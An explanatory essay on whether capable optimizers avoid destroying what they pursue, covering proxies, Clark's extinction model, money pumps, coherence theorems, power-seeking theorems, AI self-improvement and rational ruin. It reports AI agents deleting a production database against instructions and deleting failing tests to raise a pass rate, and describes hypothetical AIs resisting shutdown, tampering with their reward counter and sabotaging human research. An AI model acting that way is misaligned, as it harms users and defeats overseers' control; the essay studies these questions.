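# Do capable optimizers reliably avoid destroying the value they are pursuing?

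## What does it mean for an agent to destroy the value it is pursuing?

In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence research, an *optimizer* is an agent or process that selects actions by how well they serve some goal. Examples include a person choosing a mortgage, a company setting its prices and a program picking chess moves. The *goal* is whatever ranking of outcomes the choices follow, and it need not be wise, kind or even conscious. A chess program has a goal in this sense because its moves follow its estimates of winning. *Capability* is how well an agent can achieve goals across situations. It is separate from which goals the agent has, so if a programmer reverses the scoring in a strong chess program, the program becomes very good at losing instead of winning.

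How often capable agents destroy the value they are pursuing depends heavily on which cases count. Apparent examples include people who keep investing in failing projects, failing banks that make reckless bets, and AI agents that delete projects their users asked them to improve. Some of these are mistakes. Others are sensible choices that turned out badly through bad luck, or choices that served the agent well but harmed someone else.

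Most choices have uncertain results, so people usually judge them by *expected value*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a farmer can plant early or wait. Early planting has a 90% chance of a 100,000 profit and a 10% chance of a 20,000 loss from frost, so its expected value is 0.9 × 100,000 − 0.1 × 20,000, or 88,000. Waiting brings a certain profit of 60,000. Early planting is the better choice, even if frost then kills the crop. But the figures have to measure value by the farmer's own goal, which may differ from profit. If a failed crop would mean losing the farm, the frost might count as −400,000. Early planting would then have an expected value of 50,000, and waiting would be better.

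Goals are often hard to measure, so people who build or hire optimizers tend to give them a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning, and software firms use the share of automated tests that a program passes as a proxy for working software. A proxy is useful because it usually rises and falls with the goal. But some actions raise the proxy without advancing the goal, and a more capable optimizer is better at finding them.

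### Whose goal, and what information?

To sort the cases, one has to ask by whose goal, and given what information, the action was worse than an available alternative.

A *self-defeating action* serves the agent's own goal worse than another action the agent could have taken, given what the agent knew or could easily have worked out. For example, suppose a restorer who wants to save an oil painting cleans it with paint stripper without reading the label. A safe cleaner was on the same shelf, and the restorer could have identified it by spending ten seconds reading the labels.

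The farmer who plants early and loses the crop has made a *losing gamble*, a risk that was reasonable by the agent's own goal when taken but turned out badly. Given what the farmer knew, there was no reason to think another choice would be better.

Sometimes the destruction serves the agent's goal but defeats the purpose of whoever built or employs the agent. Suppose a programmer trains a software agent to raise the share of tests that pass, and the agent deletes the failing tests. The share rises to 100%, so the agent has done about as well as it could by the goal that the training instilled. But the software is no better, and its owner has lost the tests that exposed its faults.

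An agent can also do harm that falls entirely on other people. For example, a dye works might empty its vats into a river that only the towns downstream drink from. If the works pays no fine and its owner does not care about the towns, the owner loses nothing they care about by ruining the river, so they may be callous but they are not incompetent.

Of these agents, only the restorer failed as an optimizer. The cases are easy to confuse because an onlooker usually sees the damage and has to guess at the agent's goal and the odds it faced. Judging the farmer by the dead crop ignores the odds, and calling the software agent stupid assumes that it wanted working software. The distinction matters because the cases need different remedies. Better reasoning would have saved the painting, but it would do little for the farmer, who needs insurance. It would make the software agent and the dye works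 more dangerous, because the goal or the rules have to change in those cases.

Real cases are seldom easy to classify. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The deletion plainly set back the user's goal, but whether it was self-defeating depends on what the assistant was pursuing and whether it could easily have foreseen the effect of its command. Institutions are also hard to classify, because "the agent" may be several parties with different interests. For example, a failing bank's reckless bet can be a good one for shareholders if depositors or the state will bear most of the further loss.

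The test can also be abused. An analyst who chooses the goal afterwards can make almost any action look rational, for example by supposing that the restorer secretly hated the painting. Evidence about the goal therefore has to come from outside the disputed act. It can come, for example, from the agent's behaviour in other situations, its earlier statements or, for an AI system, the rewards in its training, though these sources can conflict.

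"Could easily have worked out" can also be read more or less strictly. It has to cover more than what the agent had in mind at the time, or carelessness would never count, but less than everything an ideal reasoner could deduce, or every lost game of chess would be self-defeating. The standard also rises with capability. A novice who sails out under a sky that any experienced sailor would distrust has lost a gamble, while an experienced sailor who does the same has blundered. Greater capability prevents some errors but makes others count as self-defeating, so it doesn't follow from the definition alone that more capable agents take fewer self-defeating actions.

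### Colin Clark's extinction result

In two 1973 articles, Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, showed that a sole owner of a fishery who cared only about profit might rationally harvest a species to extinction. This is a clear example of destruction without any failure of optimization. Economists had tended to think that private ownership would protect a fishery. *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics* (Munro and Sumaila, 2015) recounts that a 1962 study of Pacific halibut by James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner had concluded that a sole owner, however impatient, would never fish a stock below the level that gives the largest sustainable catch.

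Suppose a stock of whales is worth 100 and grows 4% a year, and its owner can earn 7% elsewhere. Catching only the yearly growth earns the owner 4 a year forever, while catching every whale now and investing the 100 earns 7. Letting the herd grow and selling later does not help, since after twenty years the whales would be worth 219 and the investment 387. Selling half the herd brings in 5.5 a year, 2 from the remaining whales and 3.5 from the investment, and every further whale sold raises the total, down to the last one. Catching all the whales therefore destroys the herd but achieves the owner's goal, which was to make as much money as possible.

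Real populations do not grow at a fixed percentage, because crowding slows them. In the standard model that Munro and Sumaila set out, a stock of size x grows by rx(1 − x/G) a year, where G is the largest stock the sea can support and r is the growth rate of a small, uncrowded population. One extra animal left in the water then adds r(1 − 2x/G) to the yearly growth. If the cost of catching an animal does not depend on how many there are, the owner should let the stock build up until this yield has fallen to δ, the rate of return available elsewhere:

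r(1 − 2x/G) = δ

With r at 10% and δ at 7%, x = 0.15G. The owner reduces the stock to 15% of its natural maximum and holds it there, far below the 50% that would give the largest sustainable catch. With r at 4%, the equation has no positive solution. Even in a tiny population, an extra animal never yields more than 4%, which is less than δ, so the owner catches every animal, provided the last one still sells for more than it costs to catch.

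The conclusion depends largely on that proviso. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, showed that if the cost of catching an animal rises without limit as the species becomes scarce and harder to find, a profit-seeking owner always leaves some alive. This condition is plausible for fish scattered across an ocean, but less so for species that herd or school, such as the Peruvian anchovy, because a crew may still fill its nets until the stock is almost gone.

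The simple version works because it holds costs constant. Clark's own theorem allowed costs to rise as the stock shrinks, provided that catching the last animal was still profitable, but it required a higher interest rate. Mitchell (1993), in *The Development of the Economics of Fisheries*, reports the condition that one plus the interest rate must exceed the square of one plus the growth rate. For blue whales, which Clark assumed grow at 10% a year, the threshold is 21%. For a stock growing at 4%, it is about 8.2%, so the 7% in the example would no longer guarantee extinction.

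It also holds prices constant, which Mitchell regards as a critical flaw. Scarcity ought to push prices up, and an owner who expects this has a reason to wait. If whale prices rose by just 2.9% a year, the herd's growth and the price rise together would match the 7% return available elsewhere, and the owner would no longer gain by slaughtering the herd. Another assumption is that the owner can sell the whole herd at once at the going price. In *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, Cropper (1988) dropped this assumption and let each extra animal in the year's catch add less to the benefit. She found that a large starting stock may then survive even when the interest rate exceeds the growth rate. The simple model also leaves out the minimum viable population, below which some species die out even without hunting. Cropper found that if the stock starts close to that level, killing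 the remaining animals can pay even at a low interest rate, because rebuilding the stock would take so long.

The example also assumes that the owner's rights are secure, that the 7% is safe, and that the owner does not value whales for their own sake. Munro and Sumaila point out that the public values a species' continued existence, which a private owner will usually give little weight. The extinction may therefore be a disaster when judged by the public's goal. In this respect, profit is a proxy for what a society wants from its seas.

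Economists still dispute how often real fisheries meet the conditions. According to Munro and Sumaila, both co-authors of Clark's, Quentin Grafton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2007 that the most profitable stock is in practice larger than the one that gives the biggest sustainable catch, and that there is no threat of extinction even at high discount rates. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied that the old fears were "regrettably, not baseless". Whichever side is right, ruining a resource is still distinct from failing at one's goal, because the distinction requires only that the conditions are possible.

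The disappearance of a population does not by itself show which process caused it. *On the Economics of Extinction and Mass Extinctions* (Taylor and Weder, 2023) describes how hunters killed 10 to 15 million American buffalo in little more than ten years from 1871, after British tanners had learned to make strong leather from the raw hides. A four-man crew could take about 1,500 hides a month, worth some $4,500, when a ranch hand earned $50. Because nobody owned the herds, a hunter who held back would only have left the hides to the next crew. Clark's owner, by contrast, gives up the future income from the whales and is paid for it.

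### What "reliably" requires

A single choice can be self-defeating, but reliability concerns long runs of choices, and a low average failure rate is only part of it. Rabanser and colleagues had AI agents attempt each task five times and scored their consistency as (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. If two agents both succeed half the time overall, one that always solves the same half of the tasks scores 1, while one that has an even chance on every task scores 0. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but the second is equally likely to fail at any of them.

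The rate also has to stay low under pressure. For this reason, aviation authorities require sensors to be tested in extreme temperatures and under vibration. Rabanser and colleagues did something comparable when they made software tools fail at random and reworded instructions without changing their meaning. Most models handled the tool failures, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. An agent with something to lose also faces other pressures, such as mounting losses, a deadline or the prospect of being shut down. An agent that is careful on ordinary days but reckless when it is behind may be unfit for the work even if its average rate is low.

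If each action carries a chance p of irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss in n independent actions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At one in 10,000 per action, an agent that takes 10,000 actions has a 63% chance of at least one irreversible loss. To keep that chance to 1% over the whole run, the risk per action must be about one in a million. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Avoiding irreversible loss is a stricter requirement than making good decisions, because an agent that chooses soundly every time can still lose a gamble and, over enough risky choices, lose everything.

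Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy improved a lot but overall reliability improved only a little, although the newest models broke rules much less often. The study covers two sets of tasks. Because it measures success by the user's standard, an agent that fails through error can get the same score as one that is competently pursuing a different goal.

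## Why would a capable agent be expected to avoid this?

A self-defeating action leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. An agent that can foresee this has a reason to avoid the action, and one that can't will tend to lose out to others that can. The argument is clearest for *dominated* strategies, which are worse than some alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. Choosing a dominated strategy is a mistake no matter how the agent weighs considerations such as money and safety, so an observer can recognize the mistake without knowing those weights.

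### Money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time, although together they leave it worse off. In an example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a university in 1955 offers someone a full professorship at $5,000. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is much better. But she prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, because the title is better and the pay only slightly lower. She prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason, so her preferences form a cycle. A corrupt dean charges her $20 to switch to assistant professor, another $20 to move up to associate and a third $20 to return to full professor. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

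If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can work backwards from the last one. As an associate professor she would pay to become a full professor again, so if she accepts the associate post, she will end up back where she began, $60 poorer. She prefers to remain an assistant professor, so she stops after the first trade. That trade was not a mistake, because she paid $20 for a job she wanted more than the one she had.

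But foresight does not help if the dean arranges his offers differently. Suppose he first offers to leave her full professorship alone for $20. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange it for the associate post, and if she refuses that, for the assistant post. She knows she would accept the assistant post at the last stage, so at the middle stage she would be choosing between associate and assistant, and would choose associate. Her first choice is therefore between paying $20 to stay a full professor and becoming an associate professor, so she pays. She could have kept the same contract for nothing by refusing every offer. Gustafsson shows that a longer series of offers can take more than $1,000,000 from her, if her preferences still run in a circle when all the contracts become slightly more valuable.

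Given what she would do later, paying the dean is her best option. Planning further ahead does not fix the problem, which lies in her preferences. Such preferences can also cause losses without a swindler to exploit them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive between the three cities indefinitely, wasting time and fuel.

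### Do competition and training remove the flaws?

Competitors can profit from such flaws, so they have a reason to look for them. Omohundro argued that markets and natural selection therefore push agents towards consistency, but only where someone is currently exploiting a flaw. An AI that could examine and change its own design might also remove flaws that nobody had yet found, if the repairs did not take too many resources. *Math for AI safety* (2026) also gives selection against exploitable inconsistencies as a reason to expect consistent agents. It adds that *reinforcement learning*, the main method of training AI agents, scores their actions with numerical rewards, which gives the training an explicit objective.

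How strong this pressure is depends on how much an inconsistency costs. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates this for systems whose current forecasts differ from the forecasts they expect to make after learning more. Let D be the size of this difference, from 0 for none to 1 for the largest possible. Under the paper's betting rules, a trader who offers only bets that the system considers fair can make it lose at most this share of its starting wealth for certain:

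D / (1 + D)

The loss is a fifth of the system's wealth if D is 0.25, but only about 1% if D is 0.01. The more consistent an agent becomes, the less it can gain by removing its remaining inconsistencies, so competition may leave small ones in place. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain every day in a desert may be perfectly consistent and still lose a lot of money.

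Even large inconsistencies can survive if they are hard to exploit. Suppose three company directors vote on plans X, Y and Z. Their rankings, from best to worst, are XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Each director is consistent, but majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies still use majority votes, presumably because outsiders can rarely exploit these cycles and voting has other benefits.

Perfect consistency also takes a lot of computation. An ideal agent updates its beliefs exactly on all new evidence and compares every possible plan, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. *Math for AI safety* calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the theory of ideal agents. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that an agent with limited resources may do better not to maximize expected utility at all. The theory therefore does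 not predict how quickly or steadily real agents will approach the ideal, or whether their progress will be steady at all. In some tests, language models that reason for longer behave less consistently.

### Must a capable agent maximize expected utility?

Many writers on AI safety have made a stronger claim, that any agent which avoids dominated strategies must behave as if it maximizes *expected utility*. This is expected value with each outcome measured by how much the agent wants it. They often cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which proves that an agent's preferences fit this description if and only if they meet four conditions:

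- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, adding the same chance of a third outcome to both does not change this.
- *Continuity*: no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs a moderate gain or loss.

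Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objected that this theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are meant to make the connection, but they rest on further assumptions. Thornley mainly disputes completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. For many people it would not, so their preferences are incomplete.

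Such a person seems vulnerable to a money pump, since they might exchange the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, losing the dollar. They can avoid this by never choosing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, they would refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule blocks every money pump that targets incomplete preferences. It also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that they are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they are also in doubt. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more precisely and proves that it is false in general.

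This objection only slightly weakens the expectation that capable agents will avoid dominated strategies, because Thornley's rule gives agents with incomplete preferences a way to avoid them. It does weaken predictions that depend on such agents maximizing expected utility.

Even if they do maximize it, they may still risk losing everything. An agent that values each extra dollar equally can meet all four conditions and still repeatedly stake everything it owns on a 51% chance of doubling its money, until it is almost certainly broke. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that many kinds of behaviour trivially fit the description, even those of an "agent" that does nothing. Knowing that an agent is consistent therefore tells us little about what it will preserve unless we also know what it wants.

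### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro argued that agents with very different goals would share some aims, because the same things are useful for most goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he called these aims "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless a designer explicitly counteracts them. His talk gave the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot has a reason to resist being switched off, because it would then play no more chess, and a reason to acquire more computing power and energy, because they would help it play more or better chess.

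A capable agent also has a reason to protect its goal. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. By the agent's original standards, this would be worse than being switched off, because it would spend its future destroying what it had valued. Omohundro therefore expected agents to think very carefully before modifying themselves. He allowed for exceptions, since an agent might adopt a desire for revenge, and let its rivals know, to deter them from attacking.

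How the designer defines the goal also matters. Suppose the chess robot stores its number of wins in memory. If its goal is to maximize this proxy, it can change the number and stop playing chess, but doing so achieves nothing if its goal is to win actual games.

Omohundro meant all this as a warning that a robot that protects itself and its goal so well may be reliable by its own standards, but may also harm anyone who tries to stop it. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), objects that an agent won't necessarily take an action just because it is useful for many goals. Money would help Thorstad with many projects, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent with several goals may let someone switch it off if resisting would damage something else it values.

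### Keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of this reasoning. They used *Markov decision processes*, models in which an agent's actions move it between states and each state has a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an *optimal* policy earns as much reward as possible over time.

Suppose a robot can either shut down for good or stay on and then settle permanently in one of two rooms. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutting down gets the highest value in two of them, so staying on is better in the other four. With 99 rooms, shutting down would be best in only 1% of assignments. Turner and colleagues use "most" in roughly this sense. They take a reward function, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how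 many of the resulting reward functions favour each action.

They define the *power* of a state s as the agent's average ability to earn reward from then on, across many possible reward functions:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the part it gets for starting there. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each step's reward relative to the previous step's. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

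Turner and colleagues proved that one action is optimal at least as often as another if it leaves open a matching set of futures, with or without additional ones. Two sets match if swapping some states turns one into the other. The agent must also be unable to reach either set through a third action. They also proved that agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future tend to end up in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes if it contains a match for the smaller set. For example, optimal policies will usually not break a vase straight away, because the agent cannot put it back together. In *Pac-Man*, they usually avoid immediate death, even if the rewards are unrelated to the game's normal score, because a dead player can no longer reach thousands of other outcomes.

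These theorems describe what competent behaviour would look like for most reward functions. They do not show that capable agents avoid mistakes, because an optimal policy makes none by definition. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that agents trained on complex tasks rarely have optimal policies, and that in most real tasks the agent cannot observe everything, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

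Thorstad's main objection is to counting states. Suppose a designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it harmlessly counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal under most reward functions. A sensible agent would presumably treat Dreamland much like being switched off. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. Thorstad adds that an agent maximizes its own rewards, not rearranged versions of them. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady crossing the street, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her.

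This objection also applies to destructive actions. Keeping options open is useful for many goals, but an irreversible act serves some goals better. A demolition robot, for example, has to knock down buildings to do its job. Colin Clark's fishery owner can even gain options by killing the last whales, since the money from selling them can buy many other things.

### Caution under uncertainty

An agent that does not know which actions will serve its goal has another reason to avoid irreversible ones. The online essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has warned that an optimizer will often push anything its goal omits to an extreme. The essay argues that this is likely only if the optimizer knows its environment perfectly. An AI that wanted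 as many paperclips as possible would have to consider unknown physics, or distant rivals that might notice its factories and destroy it. It might therefore spend a long time learning, use only resources it could spare, and prefer actions it could undo.

Such caution is worthwhile only if the agent gains more from the information than it loses by waiting. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000. Its expected value is 90 − 100, or −10, so the agent should not go ahead without more information. If a test could show for certain whether the plan would work, the agent could go ahead only when it was safe, for an expected gain of 90, so the test is worth up to 90. But if failure would lose only 100, acting immediately has an expected value of 80, and the test is worth only 90 − 80, or 10. If the agent would lose more than that by waiting, perhaps because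 a rival would act first, it does better to take the risk.

One reader objected that the essay had not shown that caution is optimal, or addressed whether searching for information might itself lead to extremes. Another pointed out that an AI that wanted to study distant space might first take a large share of the Earth's resources to build a telescope. The author accepted that the original argument was incomplete, but replied that an agent in the real world cannot try every option and go back, so it has to build a model of its surroundings as safely as possible.

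The author also doubted that weaker AIs would be so careful, and thought their caution would depend on details of training, such as how much weight training gave to future rewards. Even a cautious AI might not protect people. It could store human DNA and treat killing everyone as reversible because it could recreate humanity later if necessary.

A better reason to expect restraint towards people may be that conflict is also risky for the AI. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI that could plausibly threaten humanity, but was not confident of succeeding, would have less reason to fight and more reason to cooperate. On this view, the AI compares the expected utility of cooperating with that of fighting, so its restraint could disappear as it became stronger.

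### Would an AI build its own successor?

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reason not to, because a more capable successor with different goals would threaten it in the same way that a very capable AI might threaten humans. Other writers on AI risk have usually assumed that such an AI would improve itself, since greater capability helps with almost any goal.

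Copying the original's instructions into the successor may not help. If an AI gets credit only for paperclips it makes itself, a successor with the same instructions gets credit only for its own. The two then compete for the same steel, and the successor is stronger.

Giving both AIs credit for the same paperclips would not guarantee agreement either, because an AI may learn a different goal from the one its designers reward. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Similarly, a paperclip-making AI might learn to value bending metal. If its successor learned to value casting metal instead, the successor might make more paperclips but still fail by the original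 AI's standards.

Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities: recognizing this danger, improving AI, and *aligning* a successor, which here means making sure it shares the original's goals. Salib argues that recognizing the danger is easiest and alignment is hardest. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody had solved alignment when Salib wrote. An AI able to improve itself would therefore recognize the danger before it knew how to align a successor. Salib predicted that progress would stall for a time at roughly human level, at least if the choice were left to the AIs. If alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, the AIs would not need to stop, but humans would probably solve alignment soon too.

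Omohundro also expected AIs to be careful about changing themselves, but he thought they would improve themselves anyway and work around any barriers. His disagreement with Salib depends largely on whether an AI can inspect its own goals. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to write its goals down explicitly so it could check that a new version kept them. Salib expects the goals to emerge during training, spread across billions of numbers that the AI cannot interpret. Some improvements would be less risky, such as running the same program on faster hardware, though Salib thinks even that might change an AI's priorities.

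Even an AI that understands the danger may decide to take the risk. Suppose a successor has a 20% chance of sharing the original AI's goals. If it shares them, it would achieve ten times as much as the original could, and if it doesn't, it would achieve nothing the original values. The expected result is 0.2 × 10, or twice what the original could achieve. An AI that cares only about the expected amount would build the successor, even though it would probably lose everything. Salib's argument therefore works best for AIs that have a lot to lose or little to gain from improvement.

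Competition is another problem. If 99 out of 100 AIs refuse to build a successor, the remaining one can still build one, perhaps because it is careless or has a short task and ignores what happens afterwards. A reader of the essay on cautious AI similarly predicted that a "hyperdesperate" AI would defeat the careful ones.

Salib replies that AIs might cooperate better than humans do. They might be able to show each other their code, and at first there might be very few of them. They might also sabotage human research to prevent more capable AIs from being built. But he accepts that people would probably continue to develop new AIs, and that the agreement could break down as their number grew. The careful AIs could then lose everything they had tried to protect, even if none of them had made a mistake.

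## When is it rational to risk losing everything?

An agent that makes no mistakes may still choose an action that will probably ruin it. This can happen when it aims to reach a fixed target, when others will bear most of the loss, or when it values each further gain as much as the last. The gamble is reasonable by the agent's own standards, so becoming more capable would not give it a reason to stop.

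### Threshold goals

Suppose a traveller has $20 and needs $40 for the last bus home. She can't borrow the rest, but there is a roulette table nearby. A bet on red pays even money and wins 18 times in 38, so she loses about five cents on average for each dollar she bets. Someone who just wanted more money should not play. But the traveller has a *threshold goal*, which is met only at or above a fixed level, so $20 is as useless to her as nothing.

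If she puts the whole $20 on red, she gets home with a probability of 18/38, or 47.4%. If she bets $1 at a time until she has either $40 or nothing, her chance is only 10.8%. To see why, let h(i) be her chance of reaching $40 when she holds i dollars. The next bet takes her up a dollar with probability p = 18/38 or down a dollar with probability q = 20/38, so

h(i) = p × h(i + 1) + q × h(i − 1)

Rearranging this gives

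h(i + 1) − h(i) = (q/p) × [h(i) − h(i − 1)]

Each extra dollar therefore raises her chance q/p, or 10/9, times as much as the dollar before it. If the first 20 dollars add S to her chance, the next 20 add (10/9)²⁰ × S, or about 8.23S. The two increases must add up to 1, so S is 1/9.23, or about 10.8%.

Small bets do badly because they give the casino more chances to take its share. The traveller would make about 300 of them on average, and over that many spins her luck would mostly even out, so the casino's advantage would largely determine the result.

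Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* calls these strategies timid play and bold play. A bold player stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. With $30, the traveller would stake only $10, and if she lost she could still stake the remaining $20, giving her a 72.3% chance overall of reaching $40. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved in 1965 that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are against the player. When the odds are favourable, small bets are better. If red won 51% of the time, a player betting $1 at a time would have a 69% chance of turning $20 into $40, compared with 51% for a single $20 bet.

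Biologists have applied similar reasoning to small birds in winter, which starve overnight if they have not stored enough energy by dusk. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the standard model. Let R be the reserve a bird needs, μ the average reserve it gets from a way of feeding, and σ the standard deviation, which measures how much the result varies from day to day. If the results follow a bell curve, the bird survives with probability

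1 − Φ((R − μ)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. Suppose R is 10. A bird that averages 11 is sure to survive if its food never varies, but its chance falls to 84% when σ is 1 and 69% when σ is 2. A bird that averages 9 is sure to die on constant food, but it has a 16% chance when σ is 1 and a 31% chance when σ is 2. The *energy-budget rule* therefore predicts that animals will avoid variable food when their average intake is enough and prefer it when it is not.

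The evidence for the rule is mixed. *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)* (Caraco, 1981) found that juncos preferred constant food to variable food with the same average when they were gaining energy faster than they needed, as the rule predicts. But later reviews, which Lim and colleagues discuss, concluded that experiments as a whole gave the rule only weak support. Many of the negative results came from larger species, which are in less danger of starving in a single night. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable food when travel between patches was quick. When slower travel made the environment poorer, they became indifferent to the variability but did not come to prefer it.

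Lim and colleagues argue that the rule should matter only near the threshold. When σ is 1, a bird that averages 14 is almost certain to survive whichever food it chooses, and one that averages 6 is almost certain to die. In both cases, natural selection would favour one choice over the other only weakly, if at all. An agent far below its threshold therefore won't necessarily gamble, because the available gambles may be too small to save it.

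People may also have a level of income or wealth that they try hard to stay above, which De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle (2025) call the "desperation threshold" in *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking*. Someone who is €800 short of the rent might prefer a 50% chance of €800 to a certain €500, although the gamble is worth only €400 on average. Someone who can only just pay the rent has good reason to avoid risk. The researchers surveyed 472 French and British adults monthly, asking them to choose between a 50% chance of €800 and certain sums from €100 to €700.

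Poorer people made more extreme choices in both directions. Of the 5% of responses showing the most worry about destitution or losing a home or job, 12% accepted gambles that were worse on average than the certain sum, compared with 6% of all responses, and 24% refused every gamble, compared with 17% overall. The model also predicts that risk-taking falls and then rises as people get poorer. This pattern was clear in only one of the two types of statistical model, and only when poverty was measured by people's own worries rather than their income and bills. The gambles were hypothetical, and some other factor may have made some people both worried and reckless.

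Desperate people may also take risks at others' expense. In the experiment in *Desperation and inequality increase stealing*, players who fell below a threshold became more likely to steal, and the stealing reduced trust and destroyed cooperation. However, they were playing only for a small cash bonus.

### Gambling with other people's money

A bank's owners may also like a bad bet because they will not have to pay for most of the losses. Suppose a bank has assets of 90 and debts of 100. If it closes today, its creditors get 90 and its owners get nothing. The owners have *limited liability*, which means they do not have to cover the shortfall themselves, so they receive

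max(assets − debts, 0)

Now suppose the bank can make an investment that gains 40 with a probability of 0.3 and loses 40 otherwise.

| | Close today | Investment succeeds (30%) | Investment fails (70%) | Expected result of investing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | 90 | 130 | 50 | 74 |
| Creditors receive | 90 | 100 | 50 | 65 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 30 | 0 | 9 |

The investment destroys 16 in expected value, but the owners gain 9 on average because the creditors lose 25. Economists call this *gambling for resurrection* and have used it to explain the behaviour of some failing banks. If the owners were personally liable for the debts, they would refuse the investment, since it would increase their expected shortfall from 10 to 26.

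The owners of a healthier bank would also refuse. With assets of 150, their share is worth 50. After the investment it would be worth 90 or 10, an average of 34. But the owners of a solvent bank may still gamble. With assets of 110, their share is worth 10, while the investment would give them a 30% chance of 50, worth 15 on average. In this example, the owners gain from the investment whenever the bank's assets are below about 117.

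Lenders who foresee this may refuse to lend. De Courson and colleagues cite the economist Abhijit Banerjee's similar point about poverty, that people with little to lose have no obvious reason to repay a loan, so nobody will give them one.

The creditors could instead pay the bank's owners not to gamble. If the owners received 10 for closing the bank today, they would do better than the 9 they expect from the investment, and the creditors would keep 80 instead of an expected 65. But owners who expect such a payment have less reason to keep the bank healthy.

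### Double or nothing

The traveller needed a threshold to justify her bet, and the bank's owners needed someone else to bear the losses. The agent described earlier keeps staking everything on a 51% chance of doubling its money without either condition, because it values every dollar equally.

Each round multiplies the agent's expected wealth by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02, so ten rounds multiply it by 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22. But the agent has to win all ten rounds to have anything left, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. The whole expected gain comes from that outcome, which leaves the agent with 1,024 times its starting wealth.

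The economist Tyler Cowen raised a game like this with Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Bankman-Fried had just said he felt very strongly that someone who wants the greatest total welfare should be *risk-neutral*, judging gambles only by their expected value. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing if each round had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge described him as willing to flip a coin over the survival of life on Earth. Cowen then recalled the exchange in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024).

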